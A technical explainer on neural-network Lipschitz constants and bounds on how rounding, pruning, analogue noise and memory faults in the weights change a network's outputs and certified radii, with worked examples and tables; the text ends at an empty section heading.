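# How weight perturbations change a neural network's Lipschitz sensitivity

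## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how weights change after training

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the smallest number C such that the network's output never moves more than C times as far as its input. If the constant is 5, an input change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5, whatever the starting input. The constant is a worst-case measure of sensitivity. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the Lipschitz condition to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

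A neural network computes its output using numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. The weights often change again after training, because engineers round them to save memory or the hardware that stores them introduces errors. Some test results for the original network may then no longer hold. Retesting can help, but it covers only the inputs in the test, and some weight changes happen after deployment, when nobody is testing. Bounds based on the Lipschitz constant are one way to reason about the cases that testing misses.

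### How weights change

Rounding replaces each weight with a nearby value on a coarser grid, so that it takes up, say, 8 or 4 bits of memory instead of 32. Pruning sets chosen weights, or whole neurons, to zero. In both cases, the engineer has the old and new weights before deploying the network and can calculate the difference between them.

Other changes are unknown at that point. Analogue chips store a weight as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a memory cell, which differs slightly from its intended value and drifts over time. An engineer can measure the typical spread in advance, but not the error each weight will have next month. Memory faults flip single bits in digital storage, and the harm depends heavily on which bit flips. In the standard 32-bit format, for example, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives about 1.7 × 10^38. Deliberate tampering is even harder to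 predict from statistics about ordinary faults, because an attacker with access to the memory or the model file can pick the most damaging change.

This difference determines what a bound has to cover. For a rounded or pruned network, one calculation on the original and modified networks is enough. For noise, faults and tampering, the bound has to hold for every change up to an assumed size, and it may not hold if the actual change is larger.

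### The network, its Lipschitz constant and the product bound

A feed-forward network with L layers passes its input x through the layers in order. Layer l multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W_l and adds a bias vector b_l. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function σ to each entry:

h_0 = x

h_l = σ(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l), for l = 1, …, L − 1

f(x) = W_L h_(L−1) + b_L

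The most common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Write ‖v‖ for the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector v. The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is the smallest C for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C ‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y. This is the global constant. A local constant requires the inequality only for inputs in some region, such as a small ball around one test image, and so it is never larger than the global one. For a smooth function of one variable, the global constant is the steepest slope anywhere on the curve.

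An activation function is 1-Lipschitz if it never moves two numbers further apart. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are all 1-Lipschitz. The sigmoid's exact constant is 1/4, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier work that listed it as 1. GELU's constant is slightly above 1, at about 1.13, so a Lipschitz bound for a network with GELU activations needs an extra factor for each layer that applies it.

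The spectral norm s_l of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. Software usually estimates it by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and the matrix's transpose, rescaling it to length 1 each time, until the stretch settles. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a guaranteed upper bound requires adding an error allowance or computing the singular values directly. For a convolutional layer, the spectral norm is that of the large matrix that represents the whole convolution. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that this can exceed the norm of the small kernel reshaped into a matrix.

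The product bound follows by tracking two inputs through the network. The first matrix stretches the difference between them by at most s_1. The bias cancels, because both inputs receive the same one. A 1-Lipschitz activation does not lengthen the difference. The second matrix then stretches what it receives by at most s_2, and so on to the last layer, which gives

Lip(f) ≤ s_1 × s_2 × … × s_L.

A network small enough to check by hand comes from Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, who built it as a counterexample to part of an earlier estimation method. It has one input, two tanh neurons and one output. The first layer has weights (−1, −1) and biases (−1, 1); the output layer has weights (−1, 1) and bias −0.5. Written out, the network is

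f(x) = tanh(1 + x) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

Each weight matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The slope of f is the slope of the first tanh term minus the slope of its mirror image. Both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1. Maximising this difference numerically gives a Lipschitz constant of about 0.93, less than half the product bound.

The gap arises because the first layer pushes both neurons in the same direction, while the output layer responds most strongly when they move in opposite directions. The same reasoning applies to large networks. The product bound is exact only when the output direction that each layer stretches most is, after the activation, the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive.

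This argument does not cover some common components. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so if the block has constant C, the sum has constant at most 1 + C. Standard dot-product attention, the central component of language models, has no global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input. Luo and colleagues collect several local bounds for it, which hold only when the input stays within a stated region.

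### Why nobody computes the exact constant

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear map whose maximum stretch is the spectral norm of its matrix. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over all the patterns that inputs can produce. It is hard to compute because the number of patterns can reach 2^n for n hidden neurons.

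Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether the constant lies below a given number is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. A general shortcut is therefore unlikely to exist, because a method that always decided this in polynomial time would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Their proof starts from one of those problems, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube. The maximum always occurs at a corner, which is a list of zeros and ones, like an on-off pattern. Scaman and Virmaux choose the two weight matrices so that the squared stretch for each pattern equals the function's value at the matching corner. Computing the network's constant would then solve the original problem. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that the constant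 is also inapproximable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

The product bound avoids these problems, but it is loose and gets looser with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough that a grid search over inputs could closely approximate the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
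|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | about 1,100 |

The network's actual sensitivity hardly rises over the first three rows, while the bound rises ninefold. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, derived the same tendency for random weights. Unless the weights are very small, the expected product bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

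Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with the steepest response they measured on a sample of its training images. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger, which makes it vacuous, meaning true but too large to rule anything out. The measured value is only a lower bound, since the network may respond more steeply at points outside the sample, so it cannot prove that a network is safe. It does seem close to the true value in the cases where this can be checked. On a small problem with two inputs, the steepest response was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a search over a million points covering the whole input region, while the product bound was 389.1.

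### Margin and certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores have a useful Lipschitz constant, but the predicted label does not, because it jumps when an input crosses a decision boundary. The scores are connected to the label by the margin, which is the score of the predicted class at an input minus the highest score of any other class.

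Suppose that the input moves by a distance d. The vector of scores then moves by at most Lip(f) × d. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much, the worst case being that one falls while the other rises by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe as long as √2 × Lip(f) × d is smaller than the margin, as Tsuzuku and colleagues showed. Rearranged, this gives a certified radius:

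certified radius = margin / (√2 × Lip(f)).

An input change smaller than this radius cannot alter the predicted class. Any upper bound on Lip(f) can replace the constant, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the calculation uses the scores before the softmax.

With two classes, the calculation is simpler because only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose the small tanh network above computes that difference, so that it predicts class A when f(x) is positive and class B when it is negative. At x = 0 the margin is f(0) = 1.02. The factor √2 drops out because f is already the difference, so the product bound of 2 gives a certified radius of 1.02 / 2 = 0.51. The exact constant of 0.93 would give 1.10. The prediction changes only at a distance of 1.53, because the curve is flat at x = 0 and steepens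 gradually, whereas the certificate assumes the steepest slope from the start.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the same kinds of loss on an image classifier trained in the usual way. Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant shrank the certified radius by an estimated factor of 39.9. Using the global constant instead of a local one shrank it by a further factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local estimate and the smallest harmful input change an attack could find. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, so the split is approximate, but most of the loss clearly came from the bound on the constant.

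A certified radius guarantees only that a model's prediction does not change within that radius. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong about an input, it is guaranteed to stay wrong everywhere within the radius.

### Three questions about a changed network

People who ask whether a network "still works" after a weight change may mean any of the following:

- **Output change:** how far does the output move on the same input?
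- **Input sensitivity:** what is the Lipschitz constant of the changed network?
- **Class survival:** does the network still predict the same class?

The answers can differ sharply. Pruning a single weight in the tanh network, by changing the first output weight from −1 to 0, leaves tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

| | Original | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2 | 1.41 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.93 | 1 |
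| Margin at x = 0 | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| Certified radius at x = 0, from the product bound | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Distance from x = 0 to the nearest change of class | 1.53 | 0.45 |

Pruning moves the output at x = 0 by 0.76, which is most of the margin, but doesn't change the predicted class there. At x = −2, the prediction changes from class B to class A. Input sensitivity rises only slightly, and it does so while the product bound falls, because the deleted term had been cancelling part of the other term's slope. A falling product bound is therefore not evidence that a network has become less sensitive. The original certificate also no longer holds, since it guaranteed the same prediction within 0.51 of x = 0 and the pruned network's prediction changes at a distance of 0.45.

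The questions are still linked. Suppose only the first layer's weights change. The second layer then receives a slightly different vector, and it responds exactly as it would if a change in the network's input had caused the difference. Each later layer can amplify the error. Their combined amplification is at most the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after the error, so input sensitivity limits how far a weight error can move the output. An error in the last layer is not amplified further.

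If a change in the weights moves the scores at some input by less than the margin divided by √2, the predicted class at that input cannot change. The certified radius comes from the same argument, applied to a change in the input instead of the weights.

A bound on how much a weight change moves a network's output does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the changed network, which needs a separate bound. For example, adding the ripple 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function of one variable moves its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Two networks can therefore agree closely on every input and still differ greatly in how steeply they respond.

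## Measuring how large a weight change is in each layer

Bounds on a changed network start from one number per layer, the layer error e_l. The weight change in layer l is E_l, the changed weight matrix minus the original matrix W_l. For an input vector h, this change shifts the layer's matrix product by E_l h. The length of E_l h is at most the spectral norm of E_l times ‖h‖, so e_l can be any number at least as large as that spectral norm.

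The layer error also limits how much the layer's own sensitivity can change. Adding E_l to a matrix moves each singular value by at most the spectral norm of E_l. This standard result is often called Weyl's inequality, and Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*. The changed layer's spectral norm therefore lies between s_l − e_l and s_l + e_l.

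An engineer who has both sets of weights can compute the largest singular value of E_l directly. The formulas below are for cases where the new weights are not yet known.

### Which norm to use

The spectral norm suits guarantees about Euclidean distance, such as the certified radius. Other guarantees limit each entry of the input separately, for example by allowing no pixel to change by more than 0.01. The suitable measure for these is the largest absolute row sum, which is found by adding the absolute values of the entries in each row and taking the largest total. If no entry of h exceeds d in absolute value, no entry of E_l h exceeds d times that total. The largest single entry of E_l is the easiest to read off a number format, but bounding the output with it also requires the matrix dimensions, since thousands of small errors can add up.

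In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, Song, Fallon and Li (2020) proposed both the spectral norm and the row sum as measures of rounding error, and treated values above 1 as large. A fixed threshold is hard to defend, because an error of 1 is 2% of the layer's spectral norm if that norm is 50, but twice the norm if it is 0.5. The ratio of the error to the layer's spectral norm, e_l / s_l, is more informative.

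Compression papers often report the mean squared error of the weights instead. Multiplying it by the number of entries and taking the square root gives the Frobenius norm of E_l, which is a valid e_l because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. But it can be much larger, and a compression method that minimises the Frobenius norm may not minimise the spectral norm. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) derives a worst case for one family of methods. For an m by n matrix, the approximation with the smallest Frobenius error then has a spectral error √min(m, n) times the smallest achievable.

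### Rounding to the nearest grid value

A b-bit integer format that covers weights from −a to a has a quantisation step of D = a / (2^(b−1) − 1) (*When Bits Break Recourse*, 2026). Removing one bit roughly doubles the step. Rounding to nearest moves a weight inside the range by at most D/2. A weight outside the range moves to the nearest end of the range, which can be more than D/2 away.

If all mn weights are inside the range, the squared errors sum to at most mn × D²/4, and so

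e_l ≤ (D/2) × √(mn).

For a 512 by 512 layer, this bound is 256D. It is exact when every error is +D/2, because the errors then all add up when the layer multiplies a vector with equal entries.

Errors of mixed sign mostly cancel. If they are independent and uniform between −D/2 and D/2, each has standard deviation D/√12, and the spectral norm of a large error matrix is close to

(D/√12) × (√m + √n).

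For the 512 by 512 layer this is about 13D, a twentieth of the worst case. The gap widens with size. For a 4096 by 4096 layer, the worst case is 2048D and the formula gives 37D. The formula is an instance of a classical result on random matrices, which *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) takes from a 2018 book by Roman Vershynin.

The norm determines how much of this cancellation a bound can reflect. The table shows four measures of the same 512 by 512 matrix of rounding errors.

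| Measure of E_l | Worst case | Independent, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single entry | 0.5D | about 0.5D |
| Largest absolute row sum | 256D | about 138D |
| Spectral norm | 256D | about 13D |
| Frobenius norm | 256D | about 148D |

The row sum ignores signs, so cancellation barely helps it.

A 512 by 512 layer of independent normal weights with variance 1/512 has a largest weight of about 0.2 and a spectral norm of about 2. With these values, the worst-case formula gives e_l = 0.40 at 8 bits and 7.3 at 4 bits, while the independent-error estimate gives 0.021 and 0.37. At 4 bits, the worst-case figure is more than three times the layer's spectral norm, so it cannot rule out a rounding error that cancels the layer's weights entirely. The independent-error estimate is about a fifth of the norm.

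### When rounding errors line up

The estimate of 13D is not guaranteed to hold, because it treats rounding errors as random when each weight determines its error exactly. In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) call the independence assumption "certainly incorrect" but report that it predicts the error of rounded matrix products well for most real data. The assumption is reasonable when the step is small compared with the spread of the weights and the weights have no special position relative to the grid, because the rounding errors then fill the interval from −D/2 to D/2 evenly. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy warn that this kind of analysis can mislead at very low precision, below about 2 bits per entry.

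The estimate fails if the errors share even a small bias. If the errors in a layer have average μ, that average contributes |μ| × √(mn) to the spectral norm. In the 512 by 512 layer, an average of 0.05D contributes 26D, which is twice the random part. Always rounding down, as happens when hardware drops the lowest bits of an integer, gives an average error of magnitude D/2. The layer error is then about 256D, even for ordinary weights.

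Stochastic rounding avoids the bias by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. A single weight can then move by almost D, which doubles the worst-case bound. *Training with Fewer Bits* (2025) gives a bound on training gradients with the same factor of two. If each weight is rounded independently, the typical error in the 512 by 512 layer rises only to about 18D. Independence matters here too, because *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) shows that when several elements share one random threshold, their errors become positively correlated and stop cancelling.

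Errors can also line up with the weights. Every weight smaller than D/2 in magnitude rounds to zero, so its error is the negative of the weight, and any pattern among the small weights reappears in E_l. In an extreme case, a 512 by 512 layer with every weight equal to 0.4D would round to all zeros, leaving a layer error of 205D. Real layers are much less regular, but many of their weights round to zero. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) counted the zeros in the models of the PyTorch library after integer rounding and found an average of 13% at 8 bits, 35% at 4 bits and 59% at 2 bits.

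Some quantisers choose each rounded weight to offset earlier errors on sample data, as in *Unified Stochastic Framework for Neural Network Quantization and Pruning* (Zhang and Saab, 2024). This makes the errors depend on one another, so the independent-error estimate does not apply to these quantisers.

Even when the estimated size is correct, two weight changes of the same size can harm accuracy by different amounts. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compared rounding error with random Gaussian noise of the same relative size, at the lowest precision the networks could tolerate. Rounding error was up to about 1.5 times as harmful to accuracy as the noise in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and about equally harmful in plain feed-forward networks.

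### Four-bit floating-point formats

Two recent 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, store each weight as one of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of neighbouring weights, so they have no single step D. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 weights and a power of two as the scale (*Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?*, 2026). NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, with an 8-bit floating-point scale for each block and a further 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

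The gaps between representable values grow from 0.5 near zero to 2 at the top. If the scale maps a block's largest weight to 6, rounding can move a large weight by up to 17% of that maximum and a small one by up to 4%. Squaring the largest possible movement of each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root gives an upper bound on the layer's error.

The simple model of typical error adds independent noise to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. Ben David, Meir and Ordentlich (2026) report in *OSFP4* that this model works well for 8-bit floating point but fails for FP4, whose two exponent bits cover too narrow a range. They replace it with a model in which the scale is slightly random. In that model, a weight's typical error is at least about 10% of the weight. A block reaches that minimum only if its largest entry is at most four times its smallest, which they say is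 rare in language models.

Most published measurements are of mean squared error. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) rounded matrices of normally distributed numbers and found MXFP4's mean squared error to be 1.43 times NVFP4's, which makes the typical error about 20% larger. The comparison leaves out cases where values came near the limits of NVFP4's range, where NVFP4's error rose sharply. Real weights can also include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found much heavier tails in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Large weights are a particular problem for MXFP4 because a power-of-two scale usually cannot match a block's largest weight to the largest value on the grid. *M2XFP* (2026) removed most of MXFP4's disadvantage in language-model accuracy by keeping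 only that one weight per block in 16-bit precision.

Huang and colleagues instead measured how singular values changed when they simulated NVFP4 on matrices from the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2, a small language model. Read as relative errors, following their definition, the distortions were about 2% to 5% for the largest 30% of singular values and approached 18% for the smallest. The smaller distortion at the top is mildly reassuring for the product bound, which uses only the largest singular value of each layer. However, a shift in singular values gives only a lower limit on the layer error. For example, reversing the sign of every weight leaves all the singular values unchanged but produces a layer error of 2s_l.

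### Pruning

When a layer is pruned, E_l is the matrix of removed weights with their signs reversed. Removing one weight w gives a layer error e_l of |w|. Removing all the weights into one neuron gives an error equal to the Euclidean length of that neuron's row in the weight matrix. If pruning removes k weights, none larger than t in magnitude, then e_l is at most t√k.

Deleting weights looks as if it could only make a layer less sensitive, but it can raise the spectral norm. Take the matrix

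[[1, 1], [1, −1]],

whose spectral norm is √2, or 1.414. Replacing the −1 with zero gives [[1, 1], [1, 0]], whose spectral norm is 1.618. Before pruning, the two columns were at right angles, so their contributions could not reinforce each other. After pruning they point partly the same way, and an input that uses both gets a longer output. In the tanh network of the previous section, pruning raised the Lipschitz constant while the product bound fell. Here the spectral norm itself rises, so the product bound can rise too.

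Pruning never increases the largest absolute row sum, since setting an entry to zero removes its absolute value from the row's sum. In this example, the largest sum stays at 2. Removing whole rows or columns also never increases the spectral norm, because a submatrix's spectral norm cannot exceed that of the full matrix.

Starting from 16-bit weights, Kuzmin and colleagues compared the error from rounding to 4-bit integers with the error from pruning 75% of the weights. The two give equal compression if we ignore the memory needed to record which weights remain. For normally distributed weights, the signal-to-noise ratio was 19.1 decibels for rounding and 5.6 for pruning, which means the typical error was 11% of the typical weight for rounding and 52% for pruning. For the 512 by 512 layer with independent normal weights and spectral norm 2, these figures give layer errors of about 0.22 and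 1.05. The rounding error is lower than the earlier 0.37 because Kuzmin and colleagues clipped the largest weights whenever that reduced the overall squared error.

Outliers narrow the gap because they stretch the rounding grid but have little effect on pruning, which removes only the smallest weights. On weights from 46 PyTorch models and three language models of about 3 billion parameters, pruning gave the smaller error mainly at high compression and in layers with heavy tails. Accuracy after retraining mostly followed the same pattern. MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, scored 71.7% originally, 70.9% with 4-bit weights and 48.0% with 75% of its weights pruned. At the equivalent of 2 bits, the larger ResNet-50 scored 74.3% with pruning and 72.3% with quantization. The study covers only integer grids, so it does not show how pruning compares with the newer block formats.

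### Analogue noise

If analogue hardware adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, the random-matrix formula applies directly, and the layer error exceeds σ(√m + √n + t) with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). For a 512 by 512 layer and t = 5, the bound e_l = 50.3σ fails in fewer than one case in 100,000. In a network with many layers, these failure probabilities add up. No finite bound is certain to hold, because Gaussian noise has no maximum.

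Drift that affects all cells alike needs a separate term. If every conductance falls by 3%, then E_l = −0.03 W_l and the layer error is exactly 0.03 s_l.

### Memory faults

A single faulty weight produces an error matrix with one non-zero entry, so the spectral norm, the row sum and the largest entry all equal the size of the change. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps of size D. This is about ten times the typical spectral norm of the error from rounding all 262,144 weights of the 512 by 512 layer. The change is still bounded because a flipped integer remains a value the format can represent (*MCEL*, 2026). If k weights have their top bits flipped, the spectral norm of the layer error is at most 128D × √k.

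The 32-bit floating-point format puts no useful limit on how much a bit flip can change a weight. Flipping the top exponent bit, as in the earlier example of 0.5, usually multiplies a weight whose absolute value is below 1 by 2^128. The same flip turns a weight of 1 into infinity and a weight of 1.5 into "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

Many analyses of weight changes keep only the terms proportional to the error and drop products of errors, which is reasonable when e_l is much smaller than s_l. After a bit flip in a weight's exponent, the dropped terms can dominate. A bound that keeps every term still holds for a finite weight of 10^38, but it is too large to be useful. The calculation on the chip may also overflow, and bounds for ordinary arithmetic no longer apply after that.

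Range clipping restores a usable limit on the error from faults. The hardware or software records the largest absolute weight a in each layer before deployment. It replaces any stored weight above a with a, any below −a with −a, and any undefined value with zero. One fault can then change a weight by at most 2a, and k faulty weights give a layer error of at most 2a√k. If a = 0.2, this bound is 0.4 for one fault and 2 for 25 faults, and the latter equals the spectral norm of the example layer. Clipping keeps the error finite but not necessarily small, and it does not correct faults that leave a weight within the range, such as a flipped sign.

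In formats where weights share a scale, the scale needs the same protection. Flipping the top bit of an MXFP4 scale multiplies or divides all 32 weights in its block by 2^128, even though the stored 4-bit values don't change.

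## Bounding the change in a network's output

Adding up the effects of the layer errors, including their amplification by later layers, gives a bound on the output change. The bound depends only on the spectral norms s_l, the layer errors e_l and the length of the input.

### Replacing one layer at a time

Let f be a network without biases whose activation function is 1-Lipschitz and maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do. Replacing its weight matrices with the changed ones one at a time, from the first layer to the last, produces a series of networks that starts with f and ends with the fully changed network f′. The total output change is at most the sum of the changes from each replacement.

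Consider the swap at layer l. The earlier layers already have their new weights, so layer l receives the same vector before and after the swap. The later layers still have their original weights. The effect of the swap on the output is at most the product of three numbers:

- the length of the vector that arrives at layer l, which is at most ‖x‖ × (s_1 + e_1) × … × (s_(l−1) + e_(l−1)), since each changed layer k has a spectral norm of at most s_k + e_k
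- the layer error e_l, which limits how far the change in layer l can stretch that vector
- the amplification by the later layers, which is at most s_(l+1) × … × s_L.

Adding the contributions of all L swaps gives a bound on the output change. It simplifies, because writing e_l as (s_l + e_l) − s_l turns each contribution into a difference of two products, and neighbouring products cancel. What remains is

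‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖ × [(s_1 + e_1)(s_2 + e_2) … (s_L + e_L) − s_1 s_2 … s_L].

*On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin, 2025) proves the layer-by-layer sum bound for absolute row sums, and the same steps work for spectral norms.

Swapping the layers from last to first gives the same formula with different intermediate terms. The vector arriving at layer l then comes from the original network, and the later layers are the changed ones. An engineer can therefore run the original network on an input and measure the length of each arriving vector instead of bounding it by a product of norms. The resulting bound is usually smaller, but it covers only the measured inputs.

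### A three-layer example

Suppose that a network has three layers, each with s = 2 and e = 0.1, and that the input has length 1. The three swaps contribute

- layer 1: 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.400
- layer 2: 2.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.420
- layer 3: 2.1 × 2.1 × 0.1 = 0.441

and the total is 1.261, which matches 2.1³ − 2³ = 9.261 − 8. The first-order part, which ignores products of errors, is 3 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 1.2. The other 0.061 comes from errors that pass through layers that have changed too.

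No smaller bound is possible from these numbers alone. A three-layer network with one neuron per layer and weights of 2 turns an input of 1 into 8. Raising each weight to 2.1 gives 9.261, so the output changes by exactly 1.261.

If the spectral norms are 1 instead of 2, the bound falls to 1.1³ − 1 = 0.331, because the later layers amplify less. As a percentage of the product bound, however, it rises from 16% to 33%. This percentage depends only on the ratios e_l / s_l. If every ratio is 5%, the percentage is 16% for 3 layers, 63% for 10 and over 1,000% for 50.

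The rounding errors calculated earlier for a 512 by 512 layer with a spectral norm of 2 show what this means for bit widths. Before rounding, three such layers turn an input of length 1 into an output of length at most 8.

| Rounding | Layer error | Bound on the output change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, independent errors | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits, worst case | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| 4 bits, independent errors | 0.37 | 5.3 |
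| 4 bits, worst case | 7.3 | about 800 |

Only the first row leaves much room for a guarantee, and it relies on the independent-error estimate, which can fail.

A bound of 1.261 protects the predicted class for every input of length 1 whose margin exceeds √2 × 1.261 = 1.78.

### What biases add

Unchanged biases cancel when we compare the two networks at a single layer, but they still affect the bound. They can lengthen the vectors that reach later layers, and weight errors multiply those vectors. For example, the formula above gives zero at x = 0, but a network with biases usually has non-zero activations there, so changing its weights can change the output.

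The remedy is to track the length of the activations separately. Let A_0 = ‖x‖ and

A_l = (s_l + e_l) × A_(l−1) + ‖b_l‖.

The output change is then at most the sum over all layers l of A_(l−1) × e_l × s_(l+1) × … × s_L. In the three-layer example, biases of length 1 in the first two layers raise the bound from 1.261 to 1.771. With these biases, the bound at x = 0 is 0.51.

If the bias of layer l also changes, by a vector of length c_l, this adds c_l × s_(l+1) × … × s_L to the bound, and ‖b_l‖ in the formula for A_l becomes ‖b_l‖ + c_l. Bias changes of length 0.1 in all three layers raise the bound in the example to 2.52. Engineers can often avoid this increase by leaving the biases unrounded. Rounding them saves little memory, as Houache and colleagues point out, because a layer with N inputs and N outputs has N² weights but only N biases.

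An activation function that does not map zero to zero has a similar effect. The sigmoid outputs 1/2 when its input is zero, so a layer of n sigmoid neurons adds √n/2 to A_l.

### A simpler formula for small changes

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro published an earlier bound of this kind in 2018, as a step towards predicting how well a trained network performs on new data. Their lemma requires every layer error to satisfy e_l ≤ s_l / L. The output change is then at most

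2.718 × ‖x‖ × s_1 s_2 … s_L × (e_1/s_1 + e_2/s_2 + … + e_L/s_L),

where 2.718 is Euler's number. The three-layer example meets the condition, since 0.1 is less than 2/3, and the lemma gives 2.718 × 8 × 0.15 = 3.26. This is 2.6 times the layer-by-layer bound.

The extra factor comes from replacing a product with a constant upper bound. Dividing the contribution of layer l by the product of all the spectral norms leaves e_l / s_l times a factor of 1 + e_k / s_k for each earlier layer k. The condition keeps each factor at or below 1 + 1/L, and there are at most L − 1 of them, so their product is less than 2.718. Using this constant instead of the product makes the formula proportional to the errors, so it is easy to solve for the largest error that a given output change allows.

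The formula can fail if the weight changes are too large. In a network of three layers with one neuron each, raising every weight from 1 to 3 changes the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 27. This change of 26 exceeds the bound of 16.3 given by the lemma's formula.

The condition also becomes stricter with depth. In a 50-layer network, no layer's error may exceed 2% of that layer's spectral norm. The independent-error estimate for 4-bit rounding was about 19%, which the lemma covers only in networks of up to five layers. Houache and colleagues note that the result does not apply to arbitrary quantisation. The layer-by-layer bound has no such condition, but it too becomes very large when the errors are large.

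### Margins when every weight can move

Sometimes the only known limit is on individual weights, for example that no weight in layer l moves by more than δ_l. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu et al., 2021) bounds the change in the margin between two classes directly from this limit. Its theorems cover networks without biases whose activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, non-decreasing and non-negative, such as ReLU.

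Suppose first that only one layer changes, and that it is not the last. Each neuron in layer l adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights. If every weight can move by δ_l, this sum can shift by at most δ_l times ‖h_(l−1)‖_1, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. Each later hidden layer k multiplies the largest shift by at most R_k, its largest absolute row sum. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and the margin between classes i and j depends only on the difference between their two rows. If G_ij is the sum of the absolute entries of that difference, then

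margin change ≤ δ_l × ‖h_(l−1)‖_1 × R_(l+1) × … × R_(L−1) × G_ij.

If only the last layer changes, the limit is 2 × δ_L × ‖h_(L−1)‖_1. The factor of 2 is there because the weights for one class can rise while those for the other fall.

When all layers change, Tsai and colleagues add up these contributions, using activations from the changed network, as in the layer-by-layer argument. The prediction stays the same if the total is less than the predicted class's margin over every other class. As in the earlier two-class example, the factor √2 does not appear. Tsai and colleagues also use the bound as a penalty when training networks to tolerate weight changes.

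The all-layer theorem needs two corrections. First, the printed formula is missing a transpose, so it multiplies by the largest column sum of each later layer, whereas the single-layer theorem and the proof of the all-layer theorem both use row sums.

A small network confirms that row sums are correct. Its input is 1, and two ReLU neurons receive it with weights of 1. A third ReLU neuron adds their outputs, again with weights of 1, to give the score of class A. The score of class B is always 0, so the margin is 2. Raising both first-layer weights by 0.1 increases the margin to 2.2. The second layer's row sum is 2, so the row-sum bound is 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, which equals the actual change. The second layer's column sums are 1, so the printed bound would be only 0.1.

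The second correction concerns the largest possible value of ‖h_l‖_1, the size of the activations in the changed network, which the theorem requires. To find it, Tsai and colleagues raise every weight after the first layer by its limit and move each first-layer weight in the direction that increases the neuron's sum. This gives the maximum if the later weights are non-negative, but can fail if some are negative.

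For example, suppose the input is 1, the first-layer weights are (1, 1), the second-layer weights are (1, −1), and every weight can move by up to 0.1. The recipe gives a second-layer activation of 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.22, but lowering the second neuron's first-layer weight to 0.9 gives 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40. If two classes start with identical final weights, the theorem limits the margin change to 0.044, but a change of 0.08 is possible. Tracking both a lower and an upper limit for each neuron fixes this and gives 0.40 for the activation in this example.

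### Bounds based on the largest weight change

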